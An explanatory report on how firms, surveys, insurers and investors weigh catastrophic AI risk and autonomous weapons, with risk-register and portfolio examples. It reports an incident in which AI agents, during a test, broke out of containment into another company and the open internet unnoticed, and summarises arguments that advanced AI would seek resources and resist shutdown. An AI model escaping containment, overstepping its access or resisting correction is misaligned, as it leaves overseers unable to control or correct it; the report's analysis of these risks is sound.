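# How businesses and investors assess catastrophic AI risk and autonomous weapons

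## The two dangers and the people who assess them

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. For years, mainly researchers, campaigners and diplomats dealt with these subjects, but now company managers and investors do too. A company that builds or buys AI has to decide whether a danger to humanity is also a danger to its business, and a pension fund has to decide whether it may own shares in a company that makes autonomous weapons. Businesses and investors mostly make these decisions with ordinary commercial tools: risk registers, securities filings, market prices, insurance, contracts, exclusion lists and shareholder votes. How well those tools work depends on what the two dangers are, how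 good the evidence for each is, and what each assessor is paid to notice.

### The argument about superintelligence

Most of the worry about catastrophe concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may end up pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be much worse in one that plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than people do. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so such a system would have a reason to gather resources and resist correction whatever its goal. People might eventually be unable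 to stop it.

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who once wrote that the more likely danger is a system that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing something else. It also cites "gradual disempowerment", a slower process in which people lose influence over the economy, politics and culture little by little, with no identifiable moment when they lose control.

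Misuse is a shorter path because it needs only a capable tool and a person with bad intentions. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, lists engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks among the possibilities. The two paths can also combine. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that a superintelligent system could trick a human into building and releasing a virus.

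The objections apply to different links in this chain. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a second doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that assembling a pathogen is like building Lego without instructions, because sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and that the most likely result is failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even a disaster that killed billions would fall short of extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain what would kill the survivors. Both objections are strong against predictions of literal extinction but much weaker against predictions of a disaster that kills a million people.

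Other critics say the evidence is missing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are not. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, nobody had observed one, nor any AI scheming against its makers. It says unemployment, surveillance and concentrated corporate power were already doing harm. On this view, the absence of such cases after so long should lower estimates of near-term catastrophe, and talk of extinction draws attention away from the companies causing present damage.

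The inference is reasonable, but its data stop in 2025. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This was roughly the kind of unintended behavior that had been predicted, though nowhere near catastrophic in scale. It also answers part of Khlaaf's complaint, because although nobody can run an experiment on extinction, people can test whether capable systems get around their containment, as these did.

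AI researchers and others still disagree about whether this leads to systems that seek power in general. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. Yet 54% of those who read a summary of Russell's argument called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field.

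### What AI researchers estimate

Since the argument does not settle the matter, people on all sides rely on expert opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that no disaster scenario is inevitable, but argues for taking the warnings seriously because so many leading experts, many of them independent of industry, have signed a public statement about extinction risk. The signatures show that experts are concerned but not how concerned they are, so people who want numbers usually cite the survey by Grace and colleagues.

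In October 2023 the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a general question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

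| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
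| High-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. On the first question, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean, so "5%" is not a figure the field agrees on.

The second row also casts doubt on the estimates. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but with random assignment the estimate for loss of control should still be lower. Apparently, mentioning loss of control brought a vivid story to mind and raised the estimates.

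The wording of the question changed the dates even more. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, with much lower answers when the question included example odds of other rare events.

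Critics go further and say the questions themselves suggest the danger to respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the survey and declined to answer because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people already convinced of the danger. Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. Her reply is fairly good evidence that worried people were not overrepresented in the survey. It answers Dietterich's objection less well, because a question's wording is most likely to sway people who have barely considered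 the subject.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, instead asked researchers an open question about what one thing about AI most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. The team concludes that researchers mostly regard AI as "normal technology". Their sample of 4,260 was larger but came from 99,516 invitations, a yield of about 4%. The two results are compatible, because a person can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about fraud.

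AI Impacts ran the newest round of the Grace survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, of the 1,580 respondents in the analysis, those who received the general extinction question gave a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to the commentator Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The sample probably includes few people from frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable general AI, because those firms publish less than they used to. Respondents also answered a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in.

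Some of the missing insiders have since given their views. In the sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) records that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate nor slow the work. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, gave no figure but wrote of "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

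Professional forecasters have given much lower estimates. The journal version of the 2023 survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares its results with a 2022 exercise involving "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction contests. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while AI experts in the same exercise gave 3%. It is not obvious whom to believe, because forecasters are practised with small probabilities and researchers know the technology. But the researchers have also been poor at predicting timing. In 2023 they expected machines to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and AI was doing it within three.

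Part of the disagreement is about what counts as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people who quote a "P(doom)", a personal probability of existential catastrophe from AI, may mean extinction, permanent loss of power, or something looser. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Their threshold for "catastrophic" was lower, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, and a bank would probably find these estimates more usable than a probability of extinction. But a million deaths and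 a $100 billion loss are very different events, and an expert may have had only the financial loss in mind.

### Autonomous weapons and the unfinished treaty

A weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets, whether or not it uses AI. With a remotely piloted drone, a human operator may decide both what to strike and when. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, a human switches on an autonomous weapon, which then attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description, so the operator may not know which target it will hit, or when or where.

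Many systems lie in between. A drone may fly itself and leave the decision to fire to a person. Software may propose targets for officers to approve. Israel's army used two such programs, Lavender and The Gospel, in Gaza, and Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly warns against automatically treating them as autonomous weapons. In practice the boundary is unclear, because an officer who approves every suggestion without checking is hardly deciding anything. Public information often does not reveal how much a human did in a given attack, which also makes it hard for investors to classify a manufacturer.

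Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The natural forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Campaigners then asked, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

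They did not get it at the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and make recommendations on its legal status. More than 100 states favoured a treaty, but the convention decides by consensus, Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which draws on The Guardian. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. An investor whose rule is to avoid weapons banned by treaty therefore cannot yet apply it to autonomous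 weapons.

### Who does the assessing

Corporate strategists and risk officers are paid to keep a company's plans on course, so they look for anything that might interrupt sales, halt operations or bring a lawsuit. ISO 31000, a widely used standard, advises them to rank threats by likelihood and impact together. Executives' answers to surveys about AI are separate from these rankings.

Analysts outside the company ask narrower questions. An equity analyst asks whether profits will beat the expectations already in the share price. A credit analyst asks whether a borrower will repay, and cares much less about how fast the company might grow, because a bondholder receives the same interest either way. Venture investors have nearly the opposite outlook. They can lose only what they put in, and one enormous success can cover the losses from dozens of failures, so they have an incentive to look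 for companies that might succeed on that scale.

Pension funds have to pay benefits for decades, and sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, often answer to a parliament as well as having to meet financial goals. Both therefore have more reason than a trader to care about slow damage and about what citizens will tolerate. Insurers take on other people's losses in return for premiums, and they most fear a single event that produces claims from all their customers at once.

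Four ideas govern much of what these people may or must take into account. The first is materiality, the legal test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. A carmaker need not tell shareholders about a broken lift at headquarters, but must tell them about a defect that will stop sales of its main model. For events that may never happen, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about secret merger talks, that materiality depends on weighing the probability of the event against its magnitude. That test is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk because the probability is disputed and the magnitude is almost unlimited.

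Fiduciary duty requires anyone who manages other people's money to act in those people's interests. On the usual reading, a trustee of a nurses' pension fund who detests arms makers cannot sell the fund's shares in them for that reason alone if the nurses would end up poorer. The trustee can sell on a reasoned judgement that the shares are a bad risk. The details vary by country.

How much of a danger an assessor is exposed to depends on their time horizon. Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate". Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year. The underwriter of a one-year policy faces only that 1% and can revise the terms next year, while a fund that promises a pension to a 25-year-old is exposed for the whole decade and several decades after it.

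Diversification means spreading money so that no single failure does much harm. An investor with equal stakes in 500 companies loses 0.2% of the portfolio if one of them collapses, but diversification offers no protection when all 500 fall together. The investor may also lose overall when one company gains, if that company's recklessness damages the other 499. Investors with such broad holdings are known as universal owners.

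### Why the two dangers differ for a business

Autonomous weapons already have buyers, usually ministries of defence. Sales have prices and delivery dates, so an analyst can forecast the revenue and a lawyer can read the contract. The people the weapons may kill are mostly not shareholders, and their deaths need not reduce anyone's returns. The company or fund therefore mainly has to decide whether it is willing to take the money, given the legal and reputational consequences.

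A catastrophe from superintelligence would be unprecedented, so there is no record of losses. At worst, it would end all markets, destroying the AI company, its rivals, its insurer and anyone who could pay an investor who had predicted it. Refusing to hold one AI company's shares doesn't protect an investor from that outcome, whereas a fund that sells its shares in an arms maker at least stops profiting from the weapon.

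The separation is not complete. Saeri and colleagues include the deployment of autonomous weapons within one of their 24 risks, and A News reports that the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals. Some catastrophes would also stop well short of extinction. Courts, share prices and claims departments would still exist after a $100 billion loss, so commercial methods of assessment apply far more readily to such a loss than to an argument over whether the chance of the world ending is 5% or 50%.

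## What executives and investors say, and how companies rank the risk

Companies usually compare threats with a risk register, a list that gives each threat a score and a responsible manager. A danger to humanity has to fit into this list before a board can weigh it against risks such as tariffs and ransomware. The method works fairly well for catastrophes of limited size but fails for extinction.

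### How a risk register works

Managers describe each threat, then estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. They usually rate both from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, and the board discusses the risks with the highest scores first. Each risk has an owner, a named manager who has to reduce it and report on it. The estimates typically cover the next one to five years, because budgets and strategic plans don't extend further.

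An imaginary food distributor has annual sales of €400 million and a market value of €300 million. It scores likelihood from 1 (under 2% a year) to 5 (over 20%), and severity from 1 (a loss under €1 million) to 5 (over €50 million). For extinction it uses a likelihood of 1% a year, roughly equivalent to Hinton's estimate of 10% within a decade.

| Entry | Chance per year | Loss | Likelihood × severity | Owner |
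|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware shuts the warehouses for two weeks | 15% | €12 million | 4 × 3 = 12 | Head of IT |
| The AI ordering system buys far too much fresh food | 30% | €2 million | 5 × 2 = 10 | Head of purchasing |
| Fire destroys the main depot | 1% | €60 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | Head of operations |
| AI causes human extinction | 1% | Everything | 1 × 5 = 5 | Nobody |

The risk ranking places human extinction level with a depot fire and below a surplus of lettuce. The scale gives its top score of 5 to any loss over €50 million, so it doesn't distinguish extinction from much smaller losses above that threshold.

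The distributor could multiply probabilities by losses in euros instead of multiplying scores. Ransomware, with a 15% annual chance of a €12 million loss, then has an expected cost of €1.8 million a year, but it is unclear what loss to enter for extinction. If the company counts only its own market value, extinction has an expected cost of €3 million a year and moves from joint last to first. If it counts everyone's lives at €2 million each, a low figure by the standards of government safety rules, the loss is €16 quadrillion and the expected cost is €160 trillion a year, more than the world produces. Even a one-in-a-million chance would then cost €16 billion a year, which is forty times the distributor's sales and would outweigh every other entry. Counting the generations who would never be born removes any limit on the loss. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on whose losses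 the company counts, and the register has no rule for deciding that.

The planning horizon causes a different problem. Suppose the managers think the danger is real but will begin in seven years. If their risk register covers only three years, they will rate the likelihood as zero at every annual review until the danger is three years away, which may be too late to prepare.

The empty "owner" cell also matters, because nobody at a food distributor can spend money to make extinction less likely. The head of IT, by contrast, can spend €400,000 a year on backups, cut the chance of a ransomware shutdown from 15% to 5%, and save an expected €1.2 million. The distributor can reasonably leave extinction out of its risk register, since the register is there to direct money to where it helps. That argument is weak for a frontier AI company, because its own decisions affect the probability of extinction.

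### What risk managers rank

In practice, companies record AI risks that have a cost, a date and an owner. The *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026), an annual survey of risk specialists by the insurer Allianz Commercial, questioned 3,338 customers, brokers, underwriters and consultants in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025. Each chose an industry they knew well and named up to three of its most important risks. AI ranked second, named by 32% of respondents, behind cyber incidents at 42%. A year earlier, AI ranked tenth at 10%.

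Some of that jump may come from a change of label. In the previous survey the category was "New technologies", with AI only as an example. The new label also lists implementation challenges, liability and misinformation as examples, which prompts respondents to think of those risks. Respondents described operational, legal and reputational worries. The operational ones included "failed or misaligned systems", which is about as close as the results come to loss of control. When Allianz asked 1,084 of the respondents about AI's effect on their industry, 44% saw more benefits than risks and 19% saw the reverse.

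The ranking is based on how many people named a risk, which gives little indication of how large a loss they had in mind. A manager who thought AI had a small chance of killing everyone, but was sure that new tariffs would hurt next year's sales, could reasonably name tariffs and leave AI out. Allianz sells insurance and advice for many of these risks, and some respondents work for it. That might inflate concern in general, but it doesn't explain why AI overtook the other risks that Allianz insures.

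In Allianz Commercial's *Business Black Swans* (2026), the same respondents also chose the rare, very damaging scenarios they found most plausible for their own company in the next five years. Supply chain paralysis caused by a geopolitical conflict came first (51%), followed by a global internet outage (47%) and the collapse of a major financial institution or a sovereign debt crisis (30%). Respondents saw a technology-related global crisis as more distant. But one disaster that people worried about AI describe is a cyberattack that takes down the internet, so some respondents may have chosen the internet outage without thinking of AI as the cause.

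The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, got nearly the opposite result for the near future. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it surveyed 1,302 people between 12 August and 22 September 2025, 38% of them from business and 24% from academia. They rated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 global risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the biggest climb of any risk.

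AI ranked second among companies' risks in Allianz's survey and, at almost the same time, 30th among global risks over two years in the World Economic Forum's, because the surveys asked different questions. Allianz asked which risks matter most to an industry, whereas the Forum asked about damage to the world's population, economy or natural resources. A faulty chatbot, for example, can get a bank sued without affecting anyone else. The Forum also suggests that respondents may think harm from AI is still distant, or may count it under other risks, such as war or misinformation. Misinformation ranked second over two years.

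The ten-year result shows how much a short horizon can understate concern about AI. AI's severity score also had one of the largest increases, so its higher rank is not just an effect of averages that lie close together. The result does not show that respondents fear extinction, because the World Economic Forum's definition covers any negative consequences of AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. One respondent may have had unemployment in mind and another the end of humanity. The report's AI chapter is mostly about jobs, loss of purpose and military mistakes, although it calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies. Autonomous weapons are not listed separately among the 33 risks, so a reader has to look for them in the discussion of military AI, which warns that machines may misidentify threats and that crises may escalate in seconds.

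Both surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings that AI executives gave in September 2026, so neither can show whether those events changed anyone's ranking.

### What chief executives and fund managers answered

Egan's CNN article *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reported on a well-known survey of 119 chief executives at the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023. Of these, 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years, 34% said ten years, and 58% said this could never happen and they were "not worried". The 42% in the headline is the sum of the first two groups, about 50 people.

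The poll is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Because the question used the word "could", a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. The three answers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for someone who expected the danger in thirty years or didn't know. The event was invitation-only (Fortune, 2023), so the respondents were not a random sample of chief executives. The poll also came only weeks after Altman, Hinton and others signed the public statement on extinction risk.

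The answers to another question are hard to reconcile with the answers to the first. Asked whether people were overstating the potential catastrophe, 42% said yes and 58% said no. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the danger was not overstated. They may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something smaller than extinction, or may not have thought carefully about either question. The poll shows that in 2023 a large minority of a prominent group was willing to say that AI could destroy humanity. It provides no probability estimate and no evidence that any of them ran their company differently as a result.

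Bank of America asks fund managers every month to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage to markets. Its November 2026 survey covered 169 managers overseeing $461 billion. According to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech* (2026), 34% named an AI bubble and 31% a credit event at the AI "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres. Nearly two-thirds were therefore most worried that investors would lose money on AI. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that a record net 38% thought companies were investing too much.

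The monthly polls were taken both before and after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September. In the poll of 4–10 September, 28% of managers named an AI bubble as the top risk, according to the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. In October, the first poll after the warnings, the figure was 23%, and a disorderly rise in bond yields was still in first place. The figure reached 34% only in November, when, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America*, investors increasingly doubted that future income would justify the spending on data centres. A year earlier, in November 2025, it was 45%, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*.

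The October poll showed no sign that fund managers had taken the September warnings as news about their portfolios. This doesn't show that they disbelieve the warnings, because the poll question is about damage to markets, and a manager who fears extinction may still see no reason to give it as an answer.

### What investors and chief executives have said in public

Some business figures worried about AI long before these polls. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier inventions because they might copy themselves. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether, but the industry did not adopt the idea. Joy later became a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, which in 2006 raised a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and bioterrorism.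 It is uncommon for an investor to act on this kind of worry by funding defences against the danger.

Later investors who worried about AI mostly invested in AI companies. Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early backers of the AI company DeepMind. Thiel also gave money to the Singularity Institute, a small group that studied how to make superintelligence safe. Musk said he invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make a return, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI. Tallinn helped set up a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round. The reasoning is that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to own part of it and influence it. This argument has some merit, but the investments also helped create the race that these investors feared. Thiel has since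 changed his position, and in 2025 he was warning that fear of AI could lead to an oppressive world government.

The venture investor Marc Andreessen rejected the worry outright in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen argued that living things evolved to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build and own, so imagining that it could decide to kill anyone is a category error. He also compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers supported, and argued that some companies back regulation because it would keep out competitors. That concern is serious, but the argument about evolution is much weaker, because the usual case for catastrophe does not require a machine to be alive or to hate anyone.

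In May 2025 the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC about a small conference at which leading AI developers had spoken. Jones said one of them was buying land in the Midwest and stocking it with cattle and chickens, and thought the world would take the danger of AI seriously only after an accident killed 50 to 100 million people. The story is second-hand, and mainly shows that some developers were more frightened in private than their companies' publicity suggested. Jones did not turn against technology shares after hearing this, and told CNBC in October 2025 that they could still rise a long way before a final peak.

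By September 2026, people running AI companies were giving such warnings themselves. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to build it safely, and pointed to early signs of AI improving itself and to the Hugging Face break-in. Under his plan, as Huamani (2026) describes it in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, frontier companies would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so that they could watch safety work as employees do. The companies would then coordinate with help from democratic governments, and eventually governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

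Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei wanted competition-law waivers so that rivals could legally agree on a pace, while Altman said companies need not wait for them. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that he also proposed that leading AI companies let competitors test their models before release.

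Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called speed versus safety "a false choice". Huang said companies should "run as fast as you can" and stop to get things right if a product seems out of control, and that market forces would keep them in check without new laws. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Huang also called the fears "made up". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a more detailed argument for relying on the market, saying that a company whose models cause harm faces large legal liability and that customers will prefer AI they can trust. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

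Zuckerberg's argument works well for harms that a court can value in money and a company can afford to pay for. It gets weaker as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. Huang's rule works only if somebody notices the loss of control in time, and OpenAI's researchers did not know about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening.

Nearly everyone in this dispute had something to gain. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down. Companies already in the lead could benefit from a pause that keeps others behind them, and several executives said so. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supports independent evaluation but objects to limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, and that Nikesh Arora of the security firm Palo Alto Networks calls the proposal a "ninja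 move". These motives are a reason to discount everyone's confidence, but they don't show who is right about the danger. Hock Tan, whose company Broadcom makes AI chips, said the debate had "not in the least" changed the long-term outlook for those chips.

### What advisers tell companies to do

Scenario planning is meant for futures that a risk register handles badly. Planners at the oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s. Before the oil shock of 1973, they described several possible futures, including one in which oil producers sharply raised prices. Managers don't have to agree on a probability for each future. They test a plan against all of them and look for choices that would be disastrous in one. Scenario planning is useful only if it changes a decision, and much of the advice about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual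 work, does poorly by that standard.

McKinsey's 2020 paper *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* advises executives to follow developments, keep humans involved and place small bets in the parts of the business most exposed to AI. This advice is sensible, but a cautious company would follow most of it without believing in AGI. The World Economic Forum recommends retraining workers, planning for job changes and agreeing on minimum safety standards, with cooperation like that on nuclear and biological weapons. Companies can retrain workers on their own, but the Forum's main remedy for what it calls the ultimate threat is coordination, which no single company can provide.

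Allianz Commercial's consultants give more specific advice, including human oversight of automated decisions and plans for quickly withdrawing a model that malfunctions. A company that follows this advice might refuse to let an AI agent make payments unsupervised, or pay for a second supplier in case the first has to shut its model down. Companies also seem more willing to spend on threats with a known remedy. When Allianz asked 1,395 respondents how much their company would need to invest against cyber incidents, including AI-driven ones, 43% said a high amount and 47% said a moderate amount.

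A scenario about AGI can change a decision when it concerns ordinary competition. Suppose an investor can buy a call-centre business for €40 million and expects it to earn €5 million a year for ten years, or €50 million in all. If AI takes over the work after three years, the business earns only €15 million. Ignoring interest, the purchase loses money on average if the chance of that outcome exceeds about 29%. An investor who thinks AGI is likely by 2030 should therefore turn down a deal that a sceptic should accept. A scenario in which AI kills everyone is much less help to either investor, because the €40 million would be useless to them even if they hadn't spent it.

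A frontier company, by contrast, can act on the dangerous scenario directly. By mid-September 2026 OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks. The Indian Express reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while it put new safeguards in place.

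## Why an investor may leave extinction out of the calculation

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), lawyers were then preparing Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public, so investors had a practical reason to think about the warning. Few of those quoted in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* thought the warning mattered to them. Asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, said "No", and said the question doesn't really come up in meetings.

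Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on revenue, and that a company wants this kind of attention while promoting a share sale. According to Axios, the reasoning is that if AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, spending on it stops being optional, because companies and governments need AI to defend themselves. That makes sense for cyberattacks, but it is harder to name a product that protects its buyer from extinction.

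Others worried about smaller risks. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, was far more worried about operational and security failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security firm that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

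None of these people said extinction was impossible. They didn't need to, because an investor can believe in the danger and still have a good reason to ignore it.

### Why the risk cancels out

Suppose an investor has €100 to put away for ten years and can buy either AI shares or a government bond. There is an even chance that AI booms, which makes the shares worth €300, or disappoints, which makes them worth €50. The bond pays €120 either way. On average the shares are worth €175, 46% more than the bond. If there is also a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the ten years, which would make both investments worthless, both averages fall by a tenth, to €157.50 and €108. The shares are still worth 46% more on average. Even at a 90% chance of extinction, they would average €17.50 and the bond €12.

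In general, if p is the probability of extinction, any asset's expected payoff is (1 − p) times its expected payoff in the futures where people survive. This factor is the same for every asset, so it can't change their order. The order also stays the same for investors who dislike risk. They may prefer the bond's certain €120, but they would prefer it even without the extinction risk, since death is equally bad whichever asset they own. A self-interested investor can therefore accept Hinton's 10% and buy AI shares without contradiction.

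The calculation depends on the rarely stated assumption that extinction is equally likely whether AI booms or disappoints. Most people who fear AI don't believe this, because a disappointing AI would be too weak to take over. If the chance of extinction is instead 20% in a boom and zero otherwise, the overall risk is still 10%, but all of it falls in the futures where AI shares would have paid best.

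| Danger over the ten years | Average value of AI shares | Average value of the bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | €175 | €120 |
| 10% chance of extinction, whatever happens to AI | €157.50 | €108 |
| 20% chance of extinction if AI booms, none if it disappoints | €145 | €108 |
| 10% chance of a disaster that people survive but that cuts AI shares to €10 | €158.50 | €120 |

The shares still do better than the bond, but by a smaller margin. On these figures, the bond does better once the chance of extinction in a boom passes about 61%. So the argument holds comfortably for an investor who shares Hinton's estimate, but not for one who thinks successful AI will probably kill everyone.

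### Where it stops cancelling out

The last row of the table covers a disaster that people survive, after which some assets are worth much more than others. If an AI accident killed a million people and governments shut the industry down, AI shares might collapse while the bond paid in full. In the example, the bond becomes the better investment once the chance of such a disaster exceeds one in three. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulation in which diversified portfolios could hedge part of climate risk, though less than half. An investor's reason for leaving out extinction therefore doesn't apply to disasters on the scale of a bad pandemic.

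The argument also assumes that buying an asset doesn't affect the danger. This is nearly true of listed shares, since the buyer's money goes to the previous owner and not to the company. A venture fund that buys new shares pays for chips and staff, and may make a catastrophe slightly more likely. But a selfish investor would hardly notice, because raising the chance of extinction by one in a million would take less than a fiftieth of a cent off the €175. The effect matters only to investors who care about the other eight billion people, such as foundations, religious funds or conscientious individuals, and for them a small increase in risk can outweigh a large profit.

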